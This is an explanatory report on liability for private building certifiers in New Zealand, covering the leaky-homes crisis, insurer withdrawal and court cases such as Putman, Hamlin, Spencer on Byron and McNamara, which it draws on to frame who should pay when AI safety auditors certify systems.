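# Private Certifiers and Liability for Certifying AI Safety: Lessons from Building Inspection

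## What a certifier does and who can be made to pay

A certifier inspects something another party made and states in writing that it meets a standard. People rely on these statements when they buy a house or hire a supplier, because they can rarely check for themselves. Certifiers can be public bodies or private firms. Over the past four decades, New Zealand, England and several Australian states have let private firms inspect buildings in place of the council (the local authority that approves and inspects building work), and governments are now deciding who should check AI systems. When something that passed inspection turns out to be defective, a court may order the certifier, among others, to pay.

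In 2002 Christopher and Cathryn Putman bought a house in Auckland for 253,000 New Zealand dollars. A private firm, Approved Building Certifiers, had certified in April 1999 that it complied with the national building code. Soon after moving in, the Putmans found a dent in the stairwell wall and soaking wet insulation behind it. Rainwater was getting past the cladding, which the builder had not attached as its manufacturer required. In *Putman v Jenmark Homes* (New Zealand Ministry of Justice, 2004), two adjudicators put the cost of repairs at $87,000 and added $20,000 for distress.

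The adjudicators found both the builder and the certifier negligent and ordered each to pay the Putmans' full loss of $107,000. The builder had already ceased trading. The certifier's solicitors had written that its insurance policy "does not respond to this claim", which puzzled the adjudicators, since the law required certifiers to carry insurance for such claims. Seven months later, as Anne Gibson reported in the New Zealand Herald, the regulator struck the certifier off and shut its offices. That left the small company that had checked the house for the Putmans before they bought it. The adjudicators had ordered it to pay the full sum too, with a right to reclaim everything from the builder and the certifier, but that right was worth very little once both had closed.

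### Standard-setter, certifier, supervising body

ISO, the international standards organisation, defines certification as "third-party attestation related to products, processes, systems or persons" (quoted in *What is certification?*, 2021, from IAF, a now-closed association of the bodies that check certifiers). "Third-party" means that the certifier is neither the maker nor the buyer. "Attestation" means issuing a statement that something meets specified requirements. ISO adds in a note to the definition of attestation, reproduced in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, that the assurance "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees". Any legal force a certificate has therefore comes from elsewhere, usually a contract, a statute or the law of negligence.

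A certifier works between a *standard-setter*, which writes the requirements, and a *supervising body*, which decides who may certify and can restrict or withdraw that approval. For the Putmans' house, the standard-setter was the New Zealand government, whose building code required exterior walls to keep out water that could cause undue dampness or damage. Supervision limited to checking a certifier's competence is called accreditation. According to Brent Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry*, New Zealand's accreditation body examines the technical competence, resources, equipment, procedures and systems of the councils that inspect buildings today. A supervising body can also carry out back-checks, which are independent second inspections of a sample of what a certifier has passed.

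Each of these bodies can fail separately. A standard may allow a building method that leaks, a certifier may miss a breach of a sound standard, and a supervising body may spot a weak certifier but fail to stop it. The third kind of failure affected another Auckland house that Approved Building Certifiers inspected. In December 2002 the regulator restricted the firm's moisture certification to houses that followed one officially approved set of methods. In 2004 the firm issued a final certificate for the house, which was outside that limit and leaked, according to the Supreme Court of New Zealand's *McNamara and Ors v Auckland City Council* (2012). A victim might sue any of the three bodies, but the chances of success vary widely. When Layton wrote, about two decades after New Zealand opened inspection to private firms, no court had held the national supervising body liable for defective work.

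### Public, licensed and voluntary inspection

Under public inspection, council staff visit the site. The owner pays a fee but cannot choose the inspector, and anyone harmed by a careless inspection sues the council, which can raise taxes to pay damages.

Private inspection under public licence keeps the legal requirement to pass inspection but lets a private certifier carry it out. In the New Zealand scheme, the developer could choose a private certifier instead of the council. The supervising body approved each certifier for particular parts of the building code, listed those approvals and their limits on a public register, and required proof of insurance. The council had to accept the certificate and was immune from claims when it relied on one in good faith. England and Wales also let owners choose between the council and a private approver, and public bodies take over the work if a private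 firm fails. When one firm went into insolvent liquidation on 28 May 2026, about 250 building projects were to pass to the councils unless the owners found another approver within seven days of the cancellation notice, according to the government notice *Corporate Approved Inspectors Limited* (2026). Two higher-risk buildings went to the national Building Safety Regulator. This arrangement determines who finishes the inspections, but not who is liable for those the firm had already done.

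Critics of licensed inspection raise two worries that recur in the building cases. One is a race to the bottom, in which certifiers compete for clients by being lenient and standards fall across the market. The other is certifier capture, in which a certifier, or the body supervising it, comes to serve the interests of those it inspects. Both are predictable when the developer chooses and pays the inspector.

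Certification is voluntary when the law does not require it. A company might have an outside body check its quality management against the ISO 9001 standard, or its information security against ISO/IEC 27001, because customers ask for it or because it helps to win business. Certification becomes less clearly voluntary if a legislature rewards it, for example with a *safe harbour*, a rule that protects a party from liability if it meets stated conditions, such as holding a certificate. A company facing large lawsuits might then find it hard to go without one.

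### The legal terms

*Negligence* is carelessness for which the law makes a person pay. Under the four elements listed in Justia's *Torts Cases Outline*, a claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty, breached it, and thereby caused a loss. A wrong certificate does not by itself prove negligence, because a careful inspector can miss a hidden fault. Approved Building Certifiers similarly argued that nobody could have detected the faults at the final inspection. The adjudicators answered that the firm had either inspected in time to see that joints in the cladding were missing, or inspected too late and should have refused to certify work it could not check.

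A *duty of care* is a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards a person, and without one that person cannot sue for negligence. The scope of this duty matters for certifiers because the person harmed is often not the person who hired them. The Putmans had never dealt with Approved Building Certifiers and did not see its certificate until after they had bought the house. The adjudicators held that the firm still owed them a duty, reasoning that a compliance certificate is public knowledge and carries such duties "from the moment of its issue".

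*Pure economic loss* is financial loss without injury or damage to other property. If an owner finds a balcony unsafe and pays to rebuild it before anyone is hurt, the bill is pure economic loss. Courts often refuse damages for it. The barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court (2025) summarised a UK Supreme Court decision from that year, which treated the cost of repairing a defective building as pure economic loss. In general, nobody owes a duty of care to avoid causing such a loss, and the main exception is for defendants who have assumed responsibility towards the claimant. The exception applied in that case because a firm of structural engineers had promised a developer, by contract, to design with care. A family in the Putmans' position, with no contract and no dealings with the certifier, would find it much harder to win damages under that rule. New Zealand's courts were more generous to home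 buyers, which is a large part of why the certifier lost.

*Joint and several liability* means that each party at fault can be made to pay the whole loss and must then recover what it can from the others. In *Putman*, the adjudicators assigned 80% of the blame to the builder and 20% to the certifier, but their order let the family demand all $107,000 from either. A certifier that paid in full could then reclaim $85,600 from the builder, provided the builder had the money.

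*Proportionate liability* means that each party at fault pays only its own share, so the victim bears the share of anyone who cannot pay. On the same finding of blame, the certifier would have owed only $21,400, and with a builder who could not pay, the Putmans would have had to cover the remaining $85,600. MBIE's *Risk, liability and insurance in the building sector*, a policy statement from New Zealand's business ministry, treats the choice between the two rules as one question, whether the homeowner or the other defendants should carry the risk of a share that nobody can collect.

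That uncollectable share is the *residual liability*, the part of a loss that falls on whoever can still pay after other responsible parties have gone bankrupt or vanished. Changing the liability rule shifts this loss between parties but doesn't reduce it. Under joint and several liability, it tends to fall on a public body. Layton explains that New Zealand's councils were often the "last person standing" after builders and designers had gone, because councils can levy local property taxes. Private certification can remove the council as a defendant too. In *Ngahere Trust v Tucker*, another decision from the New Zealand Ministry of Justice, the council dropped out of the case because it had relied in good faith on a private firm's building certificate, and the firm was in liquidation.

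A *limitation period* is a deadline for suing, after which the defendant can defeat the claim whatever its merits. Such deadlines are a problem for building owners because defects emerge slowly. In the Weathertight Homes Tribunal's *Zhong v Auckland Council* (2011), the owners noticed a leak about six months after buying a new house in 2002, and the builder kept coming back to patch things up. In 2009 the garage door collapsed and a repairer found the timber holding it rotten, by which time the five-year guarantee on the house had expired. The event that starts a limitation period matters as well as its length, because a period that runs from the date of the certificate can expire before anyone opens the wall and finds the defect. *Developer's Diligence Recognised*, by the law firm Freeths, notes that in the engineers' case in England the developer repaired blocks of flats even though any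 claim against it by the homeowners was already out of time.

### Why people sue certifiers, and why there is often little to collect

A certifier's share of the blame is usually small, since it did not make the thing that failed. But under joint and several liability, a certifier with a 20% share can be made to pay all the damages. Its signed and dated record of checking what failed is also useful evidence for the claimant. Where a licensing scheme requires insurance, an insurer may be able to pay the claim. The *Putman* adjudicators read the insurance requirement as a sign that the legislature expected people to sue certifiers.

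That hope often fails because certifiers earn a modest fee on each job but take on a risk on the scale of the whole job. The owner of Approved Building Certifiers, who denied negligence and accused the regulator of shifting blame, told Gibson that his business had been worth $3 million and that the future of about $1 billion worth of Auckland homes, more than 300 times as much, was now in doubt. The NZ Herald's *Biggest building certifier goes into receivership* reported that a second large certifier collapsed later the same year with 1,500 homes, worth about $375 million, still under inspection. A certifier's mistakes also tend to come together, because an inspector who misunderstands a cladding system may pass the same fault on every site in the district, whereas a builder with the same misunderstanding spoils only the houses that builder puts up.

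Insurance is subject to the same pressure, because an insurer that expects many claims can refuse to renew a policy. In England, where inspection firms may not operate without insurance, Aedis Regulatory Services was overseeing thousands of projects when its policy lapsed. It could not find another and entered voluntary liquidation, according to Insurance Times' *Approved inspector applies for voluntary liquidation*.

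When a certifying firm has no money, claimants may sue the people who worked for it. The owners of two leaking apartment complexes in New Zealand, 48 units in all, sued their certifier's inspectors after the firm went into liquidation without insurance. Building Today's *Can individual building inspectors be sued in their individual capacities for negligence?* called the firm "worthless as a defendant". The inspectors asked the High Court to throw out the claims, arguing that they should share council staff's statutory immunity. The judge refused because Parliament had not written that protection into the statute, and left the claims for trial. Even if the claims succeeded, the inspectors might not have been able to pay for the repairs.

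### Why AI raises the same questions

Governments are now setting up certifiers for AI. California must publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for its independent verification organizations (IVOs), AI auditors that the state designates as expert in assessing AI risks. European Union law assigns the checking of some high-risk AI systems to notified bodies, certifiers that a member state has designated to check products before sale. The people these schemes are meant to protect cannot inspect an AI model, just as the Putmans could not see behind their stairwell wall, and an auditor will often be a much smaller company than the developer it audits. But AI differs from housing in other ways. A large AI developer, unlike a builder who closes after a few projects, may well still be in business to pay, so how a certificate affects the developer's own liability could matter more than whether the auditor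 is solvent. One faulty model can also harm many people, some physically and some only financially, and negligence law treats those two groups very differently.

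## How New Zealand opened building inspection to private certifiers, and why it ended

In December 1991, New Zealand's Parliament passed a law that let private firms inspect building work, which until then only councils could do. Approved Building Certifiers, the firm that passed the Putmans' house, existed because of this law. The building industry had complained about heavy-handed rules since the late 1970s, and as Layton recounts, a government review office and then a commission, which reported in 1988, worked out new ones. The reformers wanted cheaper and more inventive building, and they expected inspectors to provide better service once councils had to compete for the work. When the new building code took effect on 1 January 1993, New Zealand had changed both what builders had to prove and who could check it. Because the two changes came together, it is hard to tell which of them caused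 the damage that followed.

### The rules of the 1991 Act

The old rules prescribed materials and methods. The new code was *performance-based*, which meant it specified the result a building had to achieve and left the method open. Builders who wanted certainty could follow *approved documents*, published methods that inspectors had to accept. Others could propose an "alternative solution" and use tests, comparisons or expert advice to persuade the inspector that it met the code. Inspectors who had previously checked walls against a prescribed method now had to judge whether an unfamiliar design would stay dry.

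Under New Zealand's *Building Act 1991*, the owner still applied to the council for consent to build, but could hire a private certifier to check the plans and certify that the finished work would comply with the building code. If the council missed its deadline, the law treated consent as granted for any work that the certificate covered and that a certifier was going to inspect. The owner could then deduct the certifier's charges from the council's fee. When the work was finished, the owner could send the council either certificates for particular items or a single *code compliance certificate* stating that all the work met the code. If a certifier supplied the single certificate, the council did not issue its own.

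The new Building Industry Authority approved, registered and supervised certifiers. Applicants had to show qualifications, experience and knowledge of the code. Approval lasted at most two years, and each renewal required new proof of insurance on terms the Authority accepted. Certifiers could not lawfully issue a certificate without insurance.

Parliament also made rules to keep certifiers independent. A certifier could not certify a building it had helped to design or build, or one in which it had a financial interest other than its fee. A client could not make the fee depend on the certificate being issued, and a certifier could not limit its liability by contract. These rules applied to individual jobs and did not stop a dissatisfied developer from taking the next project to a more lenient firm.

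Councils were bound by certificates from firms they had no say in choosing. If a certifier became unable to finish a job, the council had to amend the consent and carry out whatever inspections it thought necessary. This duty mattered a great deal once certifiers started closing.

### Why the houses leaked

From the mid-1990s, Mediterranean-style houses became popular, especially in Auckland. They had smooth plaster-like walls, parapets, balconies and no eaves (the overhanging roof edges that keep rain off a wall). The style appealed partly because of fashion and partly because leaving out the eaves let developers fit more floor space onto a small site within the council's planning limits.

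The smooth walls were *monolithic cladding*: fibre-cement sheets, stucco or plaster-coated polystyrene, finished to look seamless. New Zealand's heavy rain often comes with wind, which drives water into any crack or joint. Cracks were likely because a timber frame moves as it dries out and as wind and small earthquakes shake it, while rigid panels do not move with it. Water also got in around windows, between storeys and where the posts of balcony handrails went through the cladding. Builders often skimped on or left out *flashings*, the strips that steer water away from such junctions.

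In February 2002 the Authority appointed a three-member group under Don Hunn, a former head of the public service, to find out what had gone wrong. *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings* (Hunn, Bond and Kernohan, 2002) described the older practice as "belt and braces". Traditional walls also leaked, but builders assumed that some water would get past the outer skin and gave it a way to drain and the wall a way to dry. Many of the new houses had no *drainage cavity*, a gap between the cladding and the frame, so the water stayed in the wall. After a change to the national timber standard in 1995, the frame was also often untreated pine, which decays quickly when wet. The group saw large sections of framing that had rotted away within two years of construction.

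An overhang, a cavity or treated timber would each have given a wall some margin for error, and many houses had none of them. The approved documents contributed because each set a minimum for its own subject, so a building that only just met several minimums at once had no margin left. Builders told the group that proper flashings and drainage would have added little to construction costs. Large housing companies that repeated proven designs generally did not have the problem. It was concentrated in one-off houses and developers' apartment complexes, where more than 50 subcontractors could work on a large site and nobody coordinated their work.

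North America had already had similar problems with monolithic cladding. Vancouver halted most building with one type of it in January 1996, and from 1997 North Carolina required such walls to have internal drainage. These walls could evidently fail in places that did not have New Zealand's law.

### Counting the houses and the cost

The damage was inside walls, and owners who feared for the value of their homes had reason to keep quiet, so early figures were guesses. Inspection records from Prendos, an Auckland surveying firm, suggested that about 60% of 287 dwellings let in unacceptable amounts of water, but people tend to hire surveyors for buildings they already suspect have problems. Hunn and colleagues instead assumed that 1,200 to 2,400 new apartments a year had monolithic cladding and that half would need repairs averaging $20,000. This put the total repair cost over a decade at $120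 million to $240 million.

In July 2009 the accountants PwC gave the government a far larger estimate, which Layton considers the most thorough. PwC put the number of leaking dwellings built between 1992 and 2008 at between 22,000 and 89,000, with a consensus forecast of 42,000. Repairing those 42,000 would cost NZ$11.3 billion in 2008 dollars, including legal and other transaction costs, or roughly $269,000 per dwelling. That is more than thirteen times the repair bill the Hunn group had assumed, probably because few people in 2002 knew how much rotten framing would need replacing. *Weathertightness, Economic Loss, Equity and Remedies* (Mosley, 2025) cites other building experts who reached $23 billion for 89,000 buildings. Because PwC's range for the number of dwellings alone was fourfold, $11.3 billion is best read as an order of magnitude.

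The $11.3 billion is not the cost of the 1991 reform, as Layton explains. A cost-benefit analysis would use prices from the year of the decision. Residential building prices rose by 102% between 1991 and 2008, so the figure is about $5.6 billion in 1991 dollars. Discounting would reduce it further, because owners paid for repairs years after Parliament acted. The analysis would also exclude any leaks that would have happened under the old rules, and it would count the benefits of cheaper and more varied building. Layton thinks it "not totally inconceivable" that the reform's benefits exceeded its costs, which falls well short of showing that they did. Even an accurate net figure would cover the new code and the private certifiers together, so it would not show whether private certification itself was worthwhile.

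A national total can also hide how much particular owners lost. Mosley describes a 61-unit townhouse complex in the Auckland suburb of Mount Albert that private inspectors passed around 2000. In 2024 it was found to have defective flashings, no cavities, and decay so bad in places that residents had to be kept out. The price of one unit dropped from $850,000 to about $420,000. Applying that drop to every unit, Mosley estimates a total loss of $26.2 million, compared with repair costs of $12.2 million to $18.3 million. The law bars claims ten years after the careless act, so the owners were well over a decade too late to sue the inspectors.

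### Were the private certifiers to blame?

Many of the people Hunn and colleagues interviewed complained that inspectors, both council staff and private certifiers, were not doing their job. The group found "little distinction between them" on performance. It called blaming the inspectors a case of "shoot the gate-keeper". It thought inspection needed improvement but did not consider it a fundamental cause of the leaks.

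Councils and private certifiers worked in similar ways. Both approved drawings that barely showed how a wall would keep water out. The Act required no particular inspections, only that the inspector be "satisfied on reasonable grounds", and there was little sign that either group routinely checked the flashings before the cladding covered them. Interviewees said more than once that the going rate for inspections was too low to pay for such checks. Many certifiers had previously been council inspectors, and neither job required a specific qualification.

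Private and public inspectors also relied on the same weak evidence about cladding, so replacing one with the other would not have changed that evidence. The Act included an official accreditation scheme for building products, but by 2002 the Authority had accredited only 11, none of them a cladding. Manufacturers instead obtained appraisals, mostly from BRANZ, the industry's research association. BRANZ had appraised about 26 cladding systems, but the Hunn group knew of no specific testing of whether they let in the weather. Inspectors accepted the appraisals with little or no challenge, partly because their lawyers advised that an appraisal should count as reasonable grounds.

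Private certifiers have a commercial incentive to be lenient that council staff do not, because developers can take their work elsewhere. In March 2003 a parliamentary committee said it was disturbed by allegations that "unscrupulous" developers and builders were pressing certifiers to pass substandard work, as Francesca Mold reported in the New Zealand Herald. Such pressure would be an early sign of a race to the bottom, but the committee was relaying allegations and could not say how often it happened. Councils were under pressure too. Some judged staff by how many consents they issued and how fast, and interviewees suspected that local politicians who wanted development were weakening standards. The Hunn group admitted that much of this evidence was anecdotal.

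No one appears to have compared the defect rates of private certifiers and public inspectors, which would show whether certifiers did worse work. Hunn and colleagues gave no rate for either group, and Mosley, looking back more than twenty years later, cites none. A raw count of leaking buildings would not be enough, because private certifiers handled about half of Auckland's 40,000 building projects a year, and leak-prone styles were most common in Auckland. Certifiers could have approved more leaking buildings simply because they inspected more of the risky kind. A fair test would have compared houses of the same type, age and district. Without one, the share of the blame that belongs to private certification is unknown, and New Zealand's experience does not prove that private certifiers do worse work than public ones.

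In the final part of its inquiry, excerpts of which Andrew Laxon published in the New Zealand Herald, the Hunn group focused more on the design of the whole regime. It criticised a reliance on "light-handed control" and said that the Authority needed stronger enforcement powers. It also noted that Parliament had left out a compulsory guarantee scheme for houses, which the commission behind the reform had proposed and considered integral to the new system. The group thought this scheme would have gone a long way towards solving the accountability problem. The Herald reported that few of the people the group interviewed wanted the old prescriptive rules back.

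### The insurers withdraw

Certifiers began to lose their insurance in 2002, before Parliament had decided anything about them. As the scale of the leaks became clear, insurers began adding new exclusions to their policies. The Authority then told certifiers that it would not renew their approvals if their insurance contained those exclusions, according to Scoop's *Make Or Break Decision Expected From BIA*.

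A1 Building Certifiers, the second-largest in Auckland, closed first, in October 2002. Its head, Rose McLaughlan, had no relevant claims against her. But Laxon reported that every insurer McLaughlan approached in New Zealand and overseas turned her down because the firm had inspected many leak-prone buildings. One of them, Lumley General, wrote that it was "impossible to quantify the risk for building certifiers". Unlike other professionals, certifiers could not work uninsured, so the Authority cancelled A1's approval. The business, which had been worth three-quarters of a million dollars, lost all its value that day.

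The closure affected 5,500 building jobs, Bernard Orsman reported in the New Zealand Herald at the time. Laxon later wrote that A1 had handled 5,500 jobs in all, worth $800 million, and that 2,500 of them were still under construction. Many were ordinary brick-and-tile houses that had nothing to do with the leaks. Councils had to take over, and their immediate worry was whether they would be liable for work A1 had already passed. The mayor of North Shore, a council in the Auckland area, accepted the duty to inspect but wanted no liability for completed work. Auckland City's principal building officer would not issue a final certificate on an A1 job until the council was sure it was fully covered. An owner could be left with a half-inspected house and nobody willing to certify all of it. The Authority's chief executive said it could do nothing because the matter was between certifiers and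 their insurers.

Approved Building Certifiers, the largest certification firm in Auckland, warned the responsible minister that if it also stopped operating, councils would have to take over more than 15,000 inspections on over 3,000 sites. Manukau's mayor brought councils, certifiers and builders together to draft a policy clause that might satisfy both the insurers and the Authority. By November only QBE still insured certifiers, and it was taking no new clients.

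Over Christmas QBE imposed new terms on the two biggest remaining certifiers, Approved Building Certifiers and Nationwide. They could no longer work on developments of more than two units or, in effect, on monolithic cladding. The terms were retrospective, so many houses they had passed five years earlier also lost their cover. Laxon and Young reported that Approved Building Certifiers' premium had risen from $20,000 to $177,000. Nationwide's rose from $50,000 to $270,000 while its cover shrank from $10 million to $1 million, so the premium was 27% of the maximum payout.

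At the same time, the Authority was narrowing certifiers' approvals, which could affect nearly finished jobs. In October 2002, one certifier issued an interim certificate for a house that lacked only its driveway and landscaping. According to the Department of Building and Housing's *Determination 2007/31* (2007), the Authority amended the firm's approval on 1 January 2003. Officials were still ruling on the house in March 2007.

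Smaller firms stopped certifying. The owner of a Rotorua business closed it because a year's profit would not cover the insurance premium, and a Whangarei firm made all five of its staff redundant and handed its work to the council. Rob Woodger, who was handling about 400 Auckland homes, announced his closure in advance so that clients could switch to the council. Des Barnes, who checked houses for prospective buyers and had never certified one, also lost his insurance despite a perfect claims record. An insurer thought his work "too close to building certification". Some certifiers estimated that private certifiers' share of the country's inspections had fallen from half before the crisis to a quarter by early 2003.

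Insurers based these decisions on the kind of building a firm had been involved with, regardless of how well it inspected. Because the law made insurance a condition of approval, insurers' judgement about cladding determined who could certify any building.

### The return to councils

The parliamentary committee that heard the allegations about developers also asked the government to decide whether to "dispense" with private certifiers. It had evidence that certifiers were passing "problem projects" to councils, which had to accept them. Members from the opposition National Party wanted to keep competition. Most of the other members wanted the government to review it, and noted that private inspectors could still work for councils as employees or contractors if only councils issued certificates.

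The bill that followed drew nearly 300 submissions, according to Scoop's *Legislation means better buildings* (2004). The resulting law still allowed private inspection, but both private certifiers and councils now had to be licensed as *building consent authorities*, through accreditation and then registration. The transitional sections of New Zealand Parliament's *Building Act 2004* (2004) gave existing certifiers until 31 May 2006 to apply. But in Scoop's *Uncertainty and chaos outcome of government decision to oust private building certifiers*, the head of the Building Industry Federation complained that the government had refused interim arrangements that would have kept them in business. He predicted delays in towns that relied entirely on private certifiers, and said the people losing their jobs would soon be doing the same work for councils.

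When Layton wrote, 69 councils held the new licence and no private body did. A likely obstacle was the requirement that a private applicant show "adequate means" to meet claims, which is hard for a firm that cannot levy taxes. The first holder from outside local government was Consentium, which is part of the state housing agency Kāinga Ora and mostly handles public housing (Kāinga Ora, *National Building Consent Authority up-and-running*, 2021).

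Consentium registered in March 2021, but as a state body it did not bring private inspection back.

Private building consent authorities had been lawful since 2004, but nobody set one up until 2025, according to Slade, in *Private building consent body offers competition*. In May of that year, the ministry conditionally approved Building Consent Approvals Limited, a Christchurch company owned by a trust, and later registered it. The company planned to seek work from group home builders, whose standard designs had generally not leaked in the 1990s.

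Unlike the 1991 Act, the current Act does not require insurance. A private authority can show that it has adequate means to pay claims in any way the ministry accepts. The company relies partly on insurance and keeps its other arrangements confidential, according to Under Construction's *MBIE clarifies private BCA liability* (2025). If it cannot pay a claim, neither the ministry nor any council has to pay instead, according to RMLA's *Registration approved for New Zealand's first standalone private sector building consent authority*.

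A second private firm, Farsight, followed in March 2026, bringing the register to 71 authorities, 68 of them councils. MBIE's *Farsight NZ LP registered as New Zealand's second private-sector standalone building consent* (2026) names a single client, the retirement-village developer Summerset. The ministry was satisfied that Farsight met its tests of impartiality and independence, but a certifier with one client has a lot to lose by refusing it a certificate.

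Since 2 June 2026, plumbers and drainlayers have been able to certify their own work, and the consent authority must again accept the certificate as proof of compliance, according to Kaipara District Council's *Self-certification of Plumbing and Drainlaying work*. Parliament's 1991 scheme was stricter on this point, because it required that the person signing had not done the work.

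## How New Zealand's councils came to pay for defective homes

New Zealand's councils mostly paid for careless inspections by their own staff, not for the mistakes of the private certifiers that collapsed. They often paid more than their share because the builder had gone out of business. Where a private certifier had signed off a building, the courts refused to hold the council liable for the certifier's work. Four cases decided between 1996 and 2012 set these rules.

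### Hamlin's foundations

In 1972 a building inspector from Invercargill City Council approved the foundations of Noel Hamlin's house. Two years later cracks appeared in the outer masonry and on a kitchen wall, and by the early 1980s the foundation wall had cracked too. Hamlin learned the cause only in 1989, when another builder told him the foundations were defective. He sued the original builder and the council. According to the Privy Council's *Hamlin v. Invercargill (City)* (1996), the trial court found both liable, but the builder was no longer in business, so the council had to pay. Private certifiers did not yet exist when Hamlin sued.

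The loss was pure economic loss, since the only thing damaged was the defective house itself. New Zealand's courts had allowed such claims against councils for about fifteen years, following English judges. In *Body Corporate No. 207624 v North Shore City Council* (2012), the Supreme Court of New Zealand traced the rule to an English decision of 1972. In that decision, Lord Denning reasoned that a council with so much power over building work, from approving plans to ordering an owner to remove faulty work, had to use that power with reasonable care. In 1990 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, abandoned the rule in *Murphy*. Invercargill's council argued that New Zealand should do the same.

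New Zealand's Court of Appeal refused because it considered conditions there different. One of its judges pointed to New Zealanders' habits of owning their homes and relying on public regulation to protect them. The council then appealed to the Privy Council in London, which was then New Zealand's final court of appeal, and lost again in February 1996. The Privy Council accepted that the question had no clear right answer and that New Zealand's judges could make their own policy choice. New Zealand's Parliament had also left the councils' liability in place when it passed a new Building Act in 1991, and the Privy Council did not think it should remove that liability itself.

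The ruling also helped owners whose defects emerged slowly, because the ordinary limitation period would start only when the defects had become so obvious that any reasonable homeowner would call in an expert. But by then Parliament had set an outer limit of ten years in the 1991 Act. Hamlin sued about eighteen years after the inspection, so he would have been too late under that limit.

### Townhouses and a hotel

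Sunset Terraces, a complex of 21 two-storey townhouses on Auckland's North Shore, was built in 1997 and 1998 with untreated timber frames and monolithic cladding. Building Today's *Sunset Terraces* reported that the owners sued the developers, the designer and the council. The Supreme Court of New Zealand, then the country's new top court, heard the council's appeal in *North Shore City Council v Body Corporate 188529 (Sunset Terraces) and Others* (2010), alongside an appeal about a second North Shore development.

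The council asked the judges to follow *Murphy* or, failing that, to limit the duty of care to modest, stand-alone houses whose owners lived in them. The judges rejected both arguments and held that a council inspecting premises designed as homes owed a duty to the first owner and to every later one, whatever the home's value or form of ownership. New Zealanders had relied on that rule for more than thirty years. The council also argued that buyers in larger developments depended on architects and engineers, but the court said that other people's duties did not excuse the council's own fault.

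A buyer did not have to show that they had read the council's certificate or known about it, because the council breached its duty when it inspected carelessly. An owner who disclosed the defects and sold at a lower price could recover the difference. These rules made a council far easier to sue than a firm that had made promises only to its own client, and joint and several liability could make the council pay all the damages.

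The next case tested whether the duty covered only homes. Spencer on Byron is a 23-storey building in Takapuna, also on the North Shore, with 249 hotel rooms and six penthouse apartments. Investors owned the hotel rooms individually and leased them to the hotel's manager for at least ten years. The developer had chosen the council as inspector, and the council certified the building in July 2001. It leaked, and repairs might cost more than $19 million. The owners of 219 of the 255 units sued, alleging that the council had approved plans that lacked enough detail and then inspected the building poorly.

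The council asked the courts to throw out the claim before trial, arguing that it owed no duty to owners of commercial property. The Court of Appeal agreed. In October 2012 the Supreme Court reversed by four judges to one and let the claim go to trial, without deciding whether the council had been careless.

The majority's main reason was that councils controlled every kind of building work in the same way and charged for doing so. Parliament had not distinguished homes from other buildings when it gave councils their powers in 1991. It had also made private certifiers liable for carelessness without limiting that liability to homes, so a narrower rule for councils would have been odd. Justice Tipping added that if owners could not sue a careless council, they would have to pay someone else to repeat its inspection to have anyone to hold responsible.

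The majority limited a council's duty to taking reasonable care to see that the work met the building code, which was a legal minimum. The council did not guarantee the quality of the building.

The council's barrister warned that the ruling would move "hundreds of millions, if not billions" of dollars of commercial losses onto ratepayers. Justices McGrath and Chambers replied that nobody had shown these figures to be right, and that if they were, councils must have been lax. They said a council could pay from its insurance or inspection fees and use rates as a last resort. They also thought a council would usually share the cost with other defendants, though they admitted that builders had sometimes gone bankrupt by the time defects appeared. A council in Invercargill's position, whose builder had vanished, had nobody to share the cost with. If builders' bankruptcies were a concern, the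 justices suggested, Parliament could set up a builders' guarantee scheme.

Justice William Young dissented. He accepted the duty to homeowners but thought that people who lost money on commercial buildings had made a bad investment, and saw no obvious reason to spread their losses among ratepayers. He was also sceptical of lawsuits as a remedy for bad building. The judges who first made councils liable had assumed that builders would be insured and that claims against councils would be rare. He wrote that these assumptions "must now evoke wry smiles" among those handling the councils' leaky-home cases. He thought that the chance of suing a council may have weakened the pressure for something better, such as insurance against hidden defects, which had covered most new private housing in Britain since about 1970.

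The judges also disagreed about whether liability improved inspection. Tipping expected the cost of insurance to make councils more careful. William Young feared that councils would impose needless requirements on builders, and cited a 2009 government review that recorded complaints of defensive behaviour. Tipping replied that excessive caution had hardly been the problem after *Hamlin*. William Young knew of very little research on how public bodies respond to new duties of care, and conceded that judges often relied on hunches. Councils faced the threat of being sued throughout the 1990s, and the leaky homes show that this was not enough to secure good inspections.

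### When the certifier exceeded its authority

In May 2012, five months before that decision, the same court had ruled on a house that no council had inspected. The trustees of the McNamara family trust had bought the house, in the Auckland suburb of Remuera, new for $3.65 million in April 2004. The developer had hired Approved Building Certifiers to check the plans, inspect the work and issue the final certificate. The regulator had restricted the firm to approved methods, and this house, mentioned in the first section, fell outside them. Its plans showed parapets, internal gutters and monolithic cladding.

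The council filed the certificate without checking it against the restriction, and on the day the sale went through, an official told the buyers' solicitors that a certificate existed. When the house leaked, the developer and the certifier were both in liquidation. The council had not inspected the house, so the trustees sued it over the certificate. They argued that it should have refused a certificate that the firm had no power to issue, and that a look at the plans would have revealed the problem. For the appeal, the judges assumed that the council knew about the restriction and that the plans would have shown the breach.

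A High Court judge let the claim go to trial, but the Court of Appeal gave judgment for the council. It reasoned that the owner had chosen a rival inspector and avoided most of the council's charges. The council had received $130, instead of the $6,588 it would have received for a full inspection. The Court of Appeal found nothing in the Act that made councils a "long-stop guarantor" for certifiers, who were supposed to be insured.

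The Supreme Court of New Zealand upheld that result by four to one. Writing for three of the judges, William Young reasoned that Parliament had wanted to create a market in which certifiers competed with councils. Certifiers could hardly compete if councils rechecked their work and owners had to pay for both inspections. Parliament had therefore required councils to accept certificates, and the judges held that this requirement covered any certificate that was valid on its face.

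They also thought that checking a certifier's authority would often mean redoing its work. Applying the approved methods took some judgement, for example about whether a roof was steep enough. The firm also wasn't allowed to certify "unusually complex" buildings, and people could disagree about which buildings those were. Council staff would have had to study the plans and then inspect the finished house, because the builder might not have followed the plans.

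Tipping reached the same result with a shorter argument. The Act protected a council that relied on a certificate in good faith. The trustees complained that the council should have known better, which amounted to alleging negligence, and the protection would have almost no effect if negligence could defeat it. The trustees had to show that the council actually knew the firm lacked authority. They could not do this by combining the knowledge of different employees, such as one who had heard of the restriction and another who had filed the certificate.

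Chief Justice Sian Elias dissented. In her view, Parliament had told councils to accept a certifier's judgement about whether a building met the code, but not to accept certificates from a firm with no power to give them. After an owner hired a certifier, the council still received monthly inspection reports, could visit any site and could cancel its consent to the work. The commission whose 1990 report led to the Act had expected councils to check that a certifier was on the register and working within its approved scope. If councils had no such duty, Elias wrote, there was "an unaccountable gap in the regulatory system", because no other body was set up to compare each certificate with the limits on the register.

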